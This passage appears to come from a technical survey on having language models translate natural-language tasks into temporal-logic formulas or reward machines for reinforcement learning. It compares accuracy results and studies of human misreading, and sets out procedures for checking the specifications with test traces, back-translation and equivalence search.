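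Wording also matters, though the evidence is thin. *LTLGuard*, which presents a system that helps small models write formulas, reports a test of a 14-billion-parameter model on six sentences with the same structure, such as "Every request is eventually granted" and "Every order is eventually shipped". Without help, the model wrote the correct pattern, G(p → F q), for three of them and G F q for the other three. On a finite trace, G F q only requires q at the last step, so a single shipment at the end would satisfy it even if other orders were still waiting. With most of the system's aids turned on, the model got all six right.

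When two of the sentences were reworded without changing their meaning, even the best version of the system, which had handled all six original sentences, failed on one of the three wordings of each. It translated "No message is left undelivered" as G delivered, which requires a delivery at every step. The test is too small to estimate an error rate, but the errors show that a simple rewording can change the formula.

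Rewording a sentence can also change its meaning. Bayat and colleagues used three language models to rephrase their sentences. They then checked the versions that none of the tested models had translated correctly, and rewrote 29.3 per cent of the paraphrases. The average score rose by about 10 points, so faulty paraphrases had caused a good part of the apparent failure. Parac and Ardon use one English sentence per task, so their repeated runs don't test sensitivity to wording.

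### Smaller models

LTLGuard is for organisations that want to run a model on their own computers. It gives the model a description of the grammar in the prompt, similar worked examples retrieved from a collection, and error messages from a parser, and it masks invalid tokens during decoding. The researchers tested several combinations of these aids on 70 sentences with known formulas. The table gives percentages of all 70 sentences, and "valid but wrong" is the difference between the two columns before it.

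| Model | Valid, no aids | Correct, no aids | Valid but wrong, no aids | Valid, all aids | Correct, all aids | Valid but wrong, all aids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.7 | 68.5 | 27.2 | 98.5 | 74.2 | 24.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 51.4 | 31.4 | 20.0 | 92.8 | 57.1 | 35.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.0 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 92.8 | 38.5 | 54.3 |
| Phi-3-mini-4B | 47.1 | 24.2 | 22.9 | 92.8 | 35.7 | 57.1 |

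For the three weaker models, the aids together raised the share of valid formulas much more than the share of correct ones. Mistral-7B went from 10.0 to 92.8 per cent valid but only from 7.1 to 38.5 per cent correct. A parser would have caught nearly all the mistakes it made without the aids, but more than half of the formulas it wrote with them were valid and wrong.

The retrieved examples contributed most to getting the formulas' meaning right. Adding them to the grammar and the masked decoding raised Mistral-Nemo's share of correct formulas from 27.1 to 67.1 per cent and Phi-3-mini's from 15.7 to 60.0 per cent. Describing the grammar in the prompt usually lowered accuracy. Without that description but with the other three aids, all four models wrote more correct formulas than with the full set, and Phi-3-mini reached 64.2 per cent.

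The examples help most when they resemble the task. On 36 difficult sentences from an earlier benchmark, the best version of LTLGuard got 75 per cent right. Its examples shared sentence patterns with 15 of the 36, and when the researchers removed the overlapping examples, the score fell to 50 per cent. Some of the answers then marked wrong were reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. "Whenever a and b do not hold" can mean that neither holds or that they don't both hold, and the model followed whichever reading its example used. Accepting reasonable alternative readings raised the score without the overlap to 63.9 per cent.

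### Which failures are visible

A loader catches an automaton that breaks the format, and all six of Parac and Ardon's failures with invented propositions were of this kind. But their tasks were short. On the harder string puzzles, models wrote automata with valid JSON and sensible-looking states that accepted the wrong strings. A format check also misses a single wrong transition, like the ones in GPT-4o's colour-order machines.

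On the logic route, the parser accepts a valid formula even if its meaning is wrong, and the compiler turns it into a well-formed automaton with the same error. The compiled automaton therefore lacks the signs of error, such as an undeclared state or two overlapping guards, that sometimes appear when a model writes the automaton directly.

A small error can also spread further in a formula than in an automaton, where a wrong transition affects one state. For example, omitting the transition from u1 to u3 in the coffee task's reward machine lifts the ban on decorations only after the pickup. In a formula, one wrong operator can change every state. If the model writes F ¬d instead of G ¬d, the agent satisfies the clause by being off the decorations for a single time step, so the ban disappears throughout the task. This error is more serious but probably easier to notice, because the trained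 agent would ignore decorations from the start. An error in one rarely visited state of an automaton could go unnoticed through many demonstrations.

On either route, a specification that is too loose is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because the error is harder to notice during training. The agent still collects its reward, and the learning curve looks normal. With a specification that is too strict, the agent earns little or nothing, and the flat curve gives the programmer a reason to check the machine. Accepting too much is also a common fault in the string puzzles.

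LTLGuard also uses a solver to look for contradictions between requirements. This check catches a wrong formula only if it conflicts with another one. In one test, the model translated "no request shall be granted" as "there is never a request", which the solver flagged because another requirement was that some request would be made. In other runs, each formula was right but the model joined them with "or" instead of "and". The joined formula is satisfiable, so the solver reports no contradiction.

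### Declining to answer

Since a program can't see most errors of meaning, another option is for the system to withhold a formula it has reason to doubt. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, add such a step after any translator. It computes two scores for each formula:

- A language model translates the formula back into English without seeing the original, and a second one rates how well the result matches the instruction.
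- The translator produces five formulas for the same instruction, and a program finds the largest group that are equivalent. If four of the five agree, the score is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

The system averages the two, so a higher number means more doubt. To decide where to stop accepting, it needs instructions for which somebody already knows the right formula. It picks the highest threshold at which

(wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (number of examples + 1) ≤ α,

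where α is the risk the user will tolerate. With 200 examples and α = 0.10, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong formulas. If new instructions resemble the examples, the guarantee is that on average no more than 10 per cent of all instructions lead to a wrong formula that the system accepts.

That percentage is a share of all instructions, including those the system does not answer. On signal temporal logic, GPT-5.2 with 20 worked examples was wrong 48 per cent of the time. At α = 0.10, the system accepted 34.7 per cent of its formulas, so up to 29 per cent of the accepted formulas could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. A user who wants the accepted formulas to be reliable needs a much smaller α, which makes the system accept even fewer.

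On ordinary LTL, the translator was wrong on 50 to 65 per cent of the sentences, depending on the number of propositions. With all the examples in one group, no threshold met the 10 per cent limit, so the system withheld everything. Sentences with one or two propositions had the highest error rate, so a short instruction isn't necessarily safe. Nearly all the errors in those sentences were a confused operator or a wrong scope. Some of the errors come from the benchmark, which gives conflicting reference formulas for 114 instructions.

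Agreement between repeated translations is a weak test by itself. When GPT-5.2's repeated translations into signal temporal logic all agreed, 37.5 per cent were still wrong. Translating the formula back into English helps catch some of these errors. In one case, an instruction required a condition to hold for a stretch of time after a trigger, but the formula attached the time limits to the trigger instead. The formula was valid, but its English translation differed from the instruction, so the system withheld the formula.

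The guarantee weakens when the test instructions differ from those used to set the threshold. When the two sets came from different levels of difficulty, the rate of accepted errors reached 15 per cent against a limit of 10. An extra filter, which rejects unusual instructions before translation, lowered the rate in five of six such cases but had no effect in the worst one. ConformalNL2LTL, an earlier system, instead builds the formula in steps and passes any uncertain step to a stronger model or to the user.

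Wang and colleagues tested only logics, but nothing in their method requires a formula. A program can check whether five automata are equivalent at least as easily as it can check five formulas, and a language model can describe an automaton in English. The method also needs examples with known answers, which are harder to supply. A company that translates thousands of robot instructions can collect a few hundred, but a person writing one reward machine can't. That person could still use the two scores as a warning, but without any guarantee about the error rate.

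## Checking the result, by eye and by tool

Parsers and format checks miss most errors of meaning, so a person has to judge whether the formula or automaton describes the intended task. Researchers have measured this skill mainly for temporal logic, where even specialists misread short formulas.

### How people misread formulas

The study in *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after two of the researchers went to a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed. The researchers then tested people in four rounds over two years. They used the first round, with 90 students, to collect typical errors. The later rounds had 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

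Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The three tasks were to decide whether a given trace satisfies a formula, translate a formula into English, and write a formula for an English sentence. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later gave similar tasks to two classes of students who had learned LTLf and to people at a research symposium on it (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*). They also tested beginners on ordinary LTL. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

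| People | Logic | Judge a trace | Put a formula into English | Write a formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57 students | LTL | at least 12 | 23 | 47 |
| 29 researchers | LTL | at least 3 | 15 | 28 |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | LTL | at least 14 | 24 | 47 |
| 22 students, 2023 | LTLf | 2 | 16 | 21 |
| 18 students, 2024 | LTLf | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| 24 people from the symposium | LTLf | 8 | 20 | 34 |
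| 31 beginners, before any lecture | LTL | 27 | 48 | 66 |
| 24 beginners, after a lecture | LTL | 20 | 39 | 63 |

The "at least" figures count only errors that fit the 2022 study's catalogue of misreadings. The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The symposium group may have done worse than the LTLf students partly because some of its members rushed. The researchers gave them 15 minutes at first, though more than half finished later. The students answered as homework, shortly after a lecture on LTLf.

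In every group, writing formulas was harder than reading them, and reading them was harder than judging a trace. That favours the logic route, where the language model writes and the person only reads. But people with training still mistranslated about one formula in six into English, and these formulas had only a few operators.

The most common misreading of "until" is that φ U ψ can be true even if ψ never happens. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 made this mistake. Someone who read formula B for the coffee task, ¬d U (c ∧ ¬d ∧ X(¬d U (o ∧ ¬d))), this way would think it accepts an agent that stands still on a clean square forever, and might reject a correct formula. Fewer people believed that φ must become false at the step where ψ becomes true.

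Readers also tend to assume a G that isn't there. The formula R → X X X R applies only to the first step: if the red light is on then, it is on again three steps later. Four of the researchers and four of the students who thought aloud read it as applying to every step. If a language model wrote F(c ∧ F o) ∧ ¬d for the coffee task, the ban on decorations would cover only the first step, and a reader who assumed a G before ¬d would approve the formula. Leaving out a G was also the most common error when people wrote formulas themselves.

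Some mistakes are specific to finite traces. No finite trace with a red light in it can satisfy G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), because each red step requires a later one. Seven answers in the LTLf study got this wrong, and some described the formula as if a trace of three steps were enough. If this formula defined the reward, the agent would be rewarded only for episodes in which the red light never comes on.

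Other mistakes make a formula allow too much. When asked to express "Red is on exactly once" as a formula, 14 people wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red) or something similar. This requires the light to be on at some step and off at every later step, but allows it to have been on earlier. Eight of the 24 such answers came from the symposium group. A formula of this kind for "deliver exactly one coffee" would reward an agent that delivered five.

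### Judging whether a formula does the job

A person checking a reward formula has to work out what it means and decide whether every trace that satisfies it would be an acceptable way to do the task. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested something close to this with signal temporal logic in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*.

Their 62 participants saw a starting position in a simple game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's movements, and chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan meets it and still loses. Each person judged 30 cases, with specifications of 17 to 49 symbols. They got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The specification was valid in half of the cases, so always answering "every plan wins" would have scored about 50 per cent.

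The participants were too ready to approve specifications. More often than not, they approved both valid specifications and ones that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning plan, find it, and stop. Someone who checked a reward formula the same way would confirm that the intended behaviour earns the reward but not look for other behaviour that also earns it.

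Thirteen participants said they were familiar with formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. Across all participants, familiarity was weakly correlated with higher scores (0.28). The familiar group was very confident, and equally so whether an answer was right or wrong. With only 13 people this is a rough result, but it suggests that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a formula is right.

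Siu and colleagues presented each specification as a raw formula, as indented English text, or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. So the symbols were not the only difficulty. Most participants had no training and the game was new to them, which would lower scores in any format.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study that Siu also worked on, found an accuracy of 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Active learning, a teaching method in which people work through the material themselves, made no significant difference, with or without feedback.

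Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that connect temporal logic with interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people can interpret formal specifications. None of the 25 had tested that claim on anyone other than its own authors.

### The evidence that reward machines are easy to read

Creus Castanyer and colleagues make a similar claim about automata in *ARM-FM*. They call reward machines from language models "both interpretable and easily modifiable" because the machines follow a specification in natural language. Their evidence is a record of their own work on seven groups of tasks. In three of these groups, a person changed the result, for example by pointing out that an agent can drop a key.

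That record shows that people who know a task well can find a fault and describe it in a sentence. It is weaker evidence that they can edit an automaton. In two of the three groups, GPT-4o made the changes after reading a person's comments, and in the third, a person changed only the sizes of the rewards. The record also doesn't show how many faults people overlooked. It lists no intervention for the Minecraft-like game, although the printed machine has the undeclared state and misplaced rewards described earlier. Unless the printed version differs from the one used, everyone who looked at this four-transition machine missed these faults.

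The ARM-FM machines have features that should help a reader, such as named events and a written instruction for each state. But Siu and colleagues' participants did no better with English text, so a preference for words isn't evidence of accuracy. Neither they nor Greenman and colleagues tested anyone on an automaton or a state diagram, so their results don't show whether the direct route's output is easier to check.

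### Weighing a short formula against a long table

Without a direct comparison, we can only compare what a reader has to do to understand each notation. Formula A, F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d, fits on one line, but the reader has to know that F includes the current step and that G covers the whole trace, including the time after the delivery. To follow an automaton, the reader only has to look up the current state and label in a table and move to the next state. People judged traces more accurately than they described formulas, and following an automaton is at least as mechanical as judging a trace.

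Following one trace through an automaton doesn't show how it handles the others. A reader of the formula can confirm that the agent may never step on a decoration by checking one clause, G ¬d, while a reader of the automaton has to check the relevant transition in every state. The coffee task has two states to check, and visiting six places in any order has 64.

A formula is probably easier to check for bans and for sets of tasks that can be done in any order, while an automaton is easier for tasks that proceed in stages or can move backwards. Parac and Ardon's split prompt produces one small machine per sub-goal. These are also easier to read than one large machine, but the reader has to trust the program that combines them.

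The logic route also produces an automaton, so its user can read both the formula and the automaton. The compiled diagram has no state names, but they are easy to add. If the compiler works by formula progression, each state's remaining formula can serve as its name. For u1 that is F o ∧ G ¬d, or "must still reach the office, and must never step on a decoration". A minimised automaton from another tool may have only numbered states, but a program can name each one after a shortest trace that leads to it. The state after {c} is then easy to recognise as "has coffee". Names written by a language model are more pleasant to read, but they can be wrong, and a reader may believe the name instead of checking the transitions.

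### A checking procedure

The four checks below work for either route, though some suit one notation better. They take a few minutes for a task the size of the coffee errand.

**Read the machine aloud as a story.** The JSON machine for the coffee task, which ends the episode at the delivery, gives a story like this:

> The agent starts without coffee. Once it picks some up on a clean square, reaching the office on a clean square earns 1 and ends the episode. With or without coffee, stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward, and any other event changes nothing.

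At each "whatever else happens", the reader should name some possible events, such as the agent spilling the coffee, visiting the coffee machine again, or waiting for a thousand steps. If any of these should make a difference, the machine lacks a transition. This check would also reveal the missing dropped-key transition that a person had to ask for in *ARM-FM*.

It also helps to ask what happens in each state when each proposition becomes true. The coffee machine has two non-terminal states and three propositions, so there are six questions. If the model had left out the transition from u1 to the dead state, the answer to "what if it steps on a decoration while carrying coffee?" would be "nothing changes". The six-place machine would need 384 questions, so this check is practical only for small machines.

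**Traces with a known answer.** The person writes a few short traces and the verdict each should get, and an ordinary program runs them through the machine or formula. A program should do this because Danso and colleagues found that language models make mistakes in judging traces. The person should write down the verdicts before seeing the output, because Siu and colleagues' participants strongly tended to agree with what they were shown. For the same reason, most of the traces should be ones that must not earn the reward.

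| Trace | Right verdict | A mistake that this trace exposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {c}, {}, {o} | success | requiring the office at the very next step, F(c ∧ X o) |
| {o}, {c} | unfinished | dropping the brackets, F c ∧ F o ∧ G ¬d |
| {c}, {d}, {o} | failure | ending the ban at the pickup, or writing ¬d without its G |
| {d}, {c}, {o} | failure | writing F ¬d for G ¬d |
| {c, d}, {o} | failure | using the guard c instead of c & !d |
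| {c}, {o, d} | failure | using the guard o instead of o & !d |

Each mistake in the last column leads to the wrong verdict on its trace. For the bare guards in the last two rows, this assumes that the program takes the first matching transition and that the line for d comes second.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) lists five questions that can suggest more traces: does anything happen that shouldn't, is something required missing, do events come in the wrong order, is a task left unfinished, and does anything happen too often or not often enough? For the coffee task, the last question suggests a trace with two deliveries.

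A person with more time can also judge random traces. If a specification gives the right verdict on all of P traces drawn at random, then with confidence 1 − δ it is wrong on at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/P of traces drawn in the same way. Sixty correct verdicts therefore give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no higher than 5 per cent. This bound is less useful in reinforcement learning, because an agent in training doesn't choose its traces at random. If a rare kind of trace earns the reward without completing the task, the agent may well learn to produce it. The hand-picked failures in the table are therefore more valuable than their number suggests.

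To check a formula or automaton, a person can give it to a language model in a new conversation, without the original sentence, and ask for an explanation in English of what it requires. The person then compares the explanation with the original sentence, whereas Wang and colleagues use a similar step in an automatic filter.

The answer is more useful when it is literal. "The agent fetches coffee and takes it to the office without stepping on decorations" fairly describes both formulas A and B, but doesn't show how they differ. A useful back-translation of A would be "At some step the agent picks up coffee, and at that same step or a later one it is at the office. At no step, before or after, is it on a decoration." The prompt should ask the model to state whether two events may happen at the same step, whether each event must happen at all, and when each ban ends.

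The model should also avoid the word "until". Greenman and colleagues point out that someone can translate Red U Green as "Red is on until Green is on" without understanding U. The English sentence also doesn't make clear whether the green light must ever come on.

A second language model can compare the back-translation with the original sentence, but it shouldn't replace the person. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns descriptions of robots into formal queries and includes a judging model. In tests on three scenarios, 95.8 per cent of the queries from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were well-formed, but 77.8 per cent had the right meaning, even when equivalent formulations counted as correct. A judge has to find the queries that are well-formed but have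 the wrong meaning, and it may make the same mistakes as the translator.

**Inspect the pieces.** nl2spec, the 2023 translator that works piece by piece, shows the user which part of the sentence became which part of the formula. The user can correct, add or delete a pair, and the model then translates the whole sentence again with the corrected pairs. For formula A the pairs would be:

| Words | Sub-formula |
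| --- | --- |
| "take it to the office" | F o |
| "Fetch coffee, take it to the office" | F(c ∧ F o) |
| "never step on a decoration" | G ¬d |

The reader can also look for words in the instruction that have no matching sub-formula. For example, nothing in F(disarm ∧ F open) corresponds to the word "first" in "First disarm the alarm, then open the door". When the model writes the automaton directly, the reader can match phrases with transitions in the same way. Matching is easier when the notation stays close to the wording, and such notation also helped the model in the NILE study.

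A program can also show when each piece is true. Here are the values for formula A on the trace {c}, {o}, {d}:

| Sub-formula | Step 1: {c} | Step 2: {o} | Step 3: {d} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F o | true | true | false |
| c ∧ F o | true | false | false |
| F(c ∧ F o) | true | false | false |
| ¬d | true | true | false |
| G ¬d | false | false | false |

A formula holds on the whole trace if it is true at step 1. At that step F(c ∧ F o) is true and G ¬d is false, so the agent did the errand but broke the ban. A reader who thought the ban ended at the delivery can see that G ¬d is the clause to change. A reader who tends to assume operators that aren't written can also see from the table that ¬d and G ¬d are different, because their rows differ at the first two steps.

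### Comparing the two routes with a tool

All of these checks depend on the reader thinking of the right question. A program can find some questions if the language model translates the same sentence twice, once into an automaton and once into a formula. The program compiles the formula and looks for a trace on which the two automata give different results.

Roy and Huang use this kind of search to compare two LTLf formulas. It starts with both formulas at the beginning of a trace, tries every possible label at each step, and keeps track of the pair of states it reaches. It visits each pair only once and stops as soon as one formula accepts and the other doesn't. It tries shorter traces first, so it returns a shortest trace that separates the formulas. If it runs out of new pairs, the formulas agree on every trace.

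The same search can compare a JSON machine with a formula once the programmer marks u2, the state after the delivery, as accepting and makes both terminal states loop to themselves on every label. The loops are needed because a program that stopped at the delivery and compared only the rewards up to that point would miss any disagreement about what happens afterwards.

With the JSON machine and formula A, the search ends after one step with the trace {c, o}. Formula A is true because F o includes the current step, but the machine has only moved to u1 and still requires a later step in the office. The person then has to decide whether an agent that picks up its coffee in the office has finished the task.

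Suppose the person answers that the office visit has to come later. The formula is then wrong, and the programmer changes F o to X F o. The next search returns {c}, {o}, {d}. The machine counts this trace as a success because its ban on breaking decorations ends at the delivery, while the formula rejects it because G ¬d covers the whole trace. The question is now whether an agent that delivers the coffee and then breaks a decoration has still done what the person asked. If the person had instead said that coffee from a machine in the office counts, the programmer would have changed the automaton, and the same question would have come up with a trace one step shorter, {c, o}, {d}.

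The two answers determine which of the four formulas for the coffee task the person wants. Someone who says that the office visit must come later and that the ban ends at the delivery wants formula B. Neither B nor the JSON machine reports success on {c, o}, and both do on {c}, {o}, {d}. The search reaches only four pairs of states, tries eight labels in each, and finds no disagreement, so B and the machine are equivalent.

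To answer either question, a person only has to say whether a short episode is acceptable, which requires no knowledge of logic. Shorter episodes are easier to picture.

Some of these questions may be irrelevant in a particular environment. In OfficeWorld, for example, {c, o} can occur only if the labelling function makes a mistake. Roy and Huang's program can restrict the search to traces that the environment allows. It would then start with {c}, {o}, {d}, and if the episode always ends at the delivery, it would produce no questions.

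Roy and Huang take the idea further. Their program lists all the formulas up to a certain size, picks two that fit the answers so far, and has the teacher judge a trace that satisfies only one of them. Each answer removes at least one candidate. In one of their examples, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. With a hint in English, the program found the right formula after the teacher had judged 16 traces, including two at the start, compared with 20 without the hint.

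The program found all 36 target formulas when it compared every candidate. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more when traces were arbitrary and 2.5 more in environments that restrict what can happen, such as an office world. The teacher in these experiments was a second program that always answered correctly. A person would sometimes make a mistake, and a single wrong answer makes the program discard the correct formula. The program also had to know roughly how long the formula would be.

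Checking only two versions takes much less work, but it can find only mistakes that make them differ. Suppose a model misreads 5 per cent of sentences, and each time it writes an automaton or a formula it also has a 5 per cent chance of a slip, such as a missing guard or a wrong operator. A single version would be wrong almost 10 per cent of the time. If slips in the automaton and the formula are independent and never produce the same error, the comparison exposes all of them. But a model that misread the sentence will usually write the same misreading twice, so about 5 per cent of the pairs that agree are still wrong.

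The real proportion could be much higher, since agreement between repeated translations was a weak test in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Versions in two notations should agree by accident less often than five attempts in one notation, but nobody seems to have measured this for reward machines. The user can make shared mistakes less likely by asking for the two versions in separate conversations, so that the model can't copy the first, or by using models from different companies. Better still, a person who knows LTLf can write one version.

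The alarm task shows that an equivalence check can miss a mistake both versions share. The formula F(disarm ∧ F open) and a simple machine that waits for "disarm" and then for "open" both accept the trace {open}, {disarm}, {open}, in which the robot opens the door, disarms the alarm and opens the door again. If only one version requires "open" to come at a later step than "disarm", the search will return a trace in which the robot does both at once. After the programmer settles that case, the search will report that the two are equivalent. It will never return {open}, {disarm}, {open}, because both versions accept it, so somebody has to add that trace to the list by hand.
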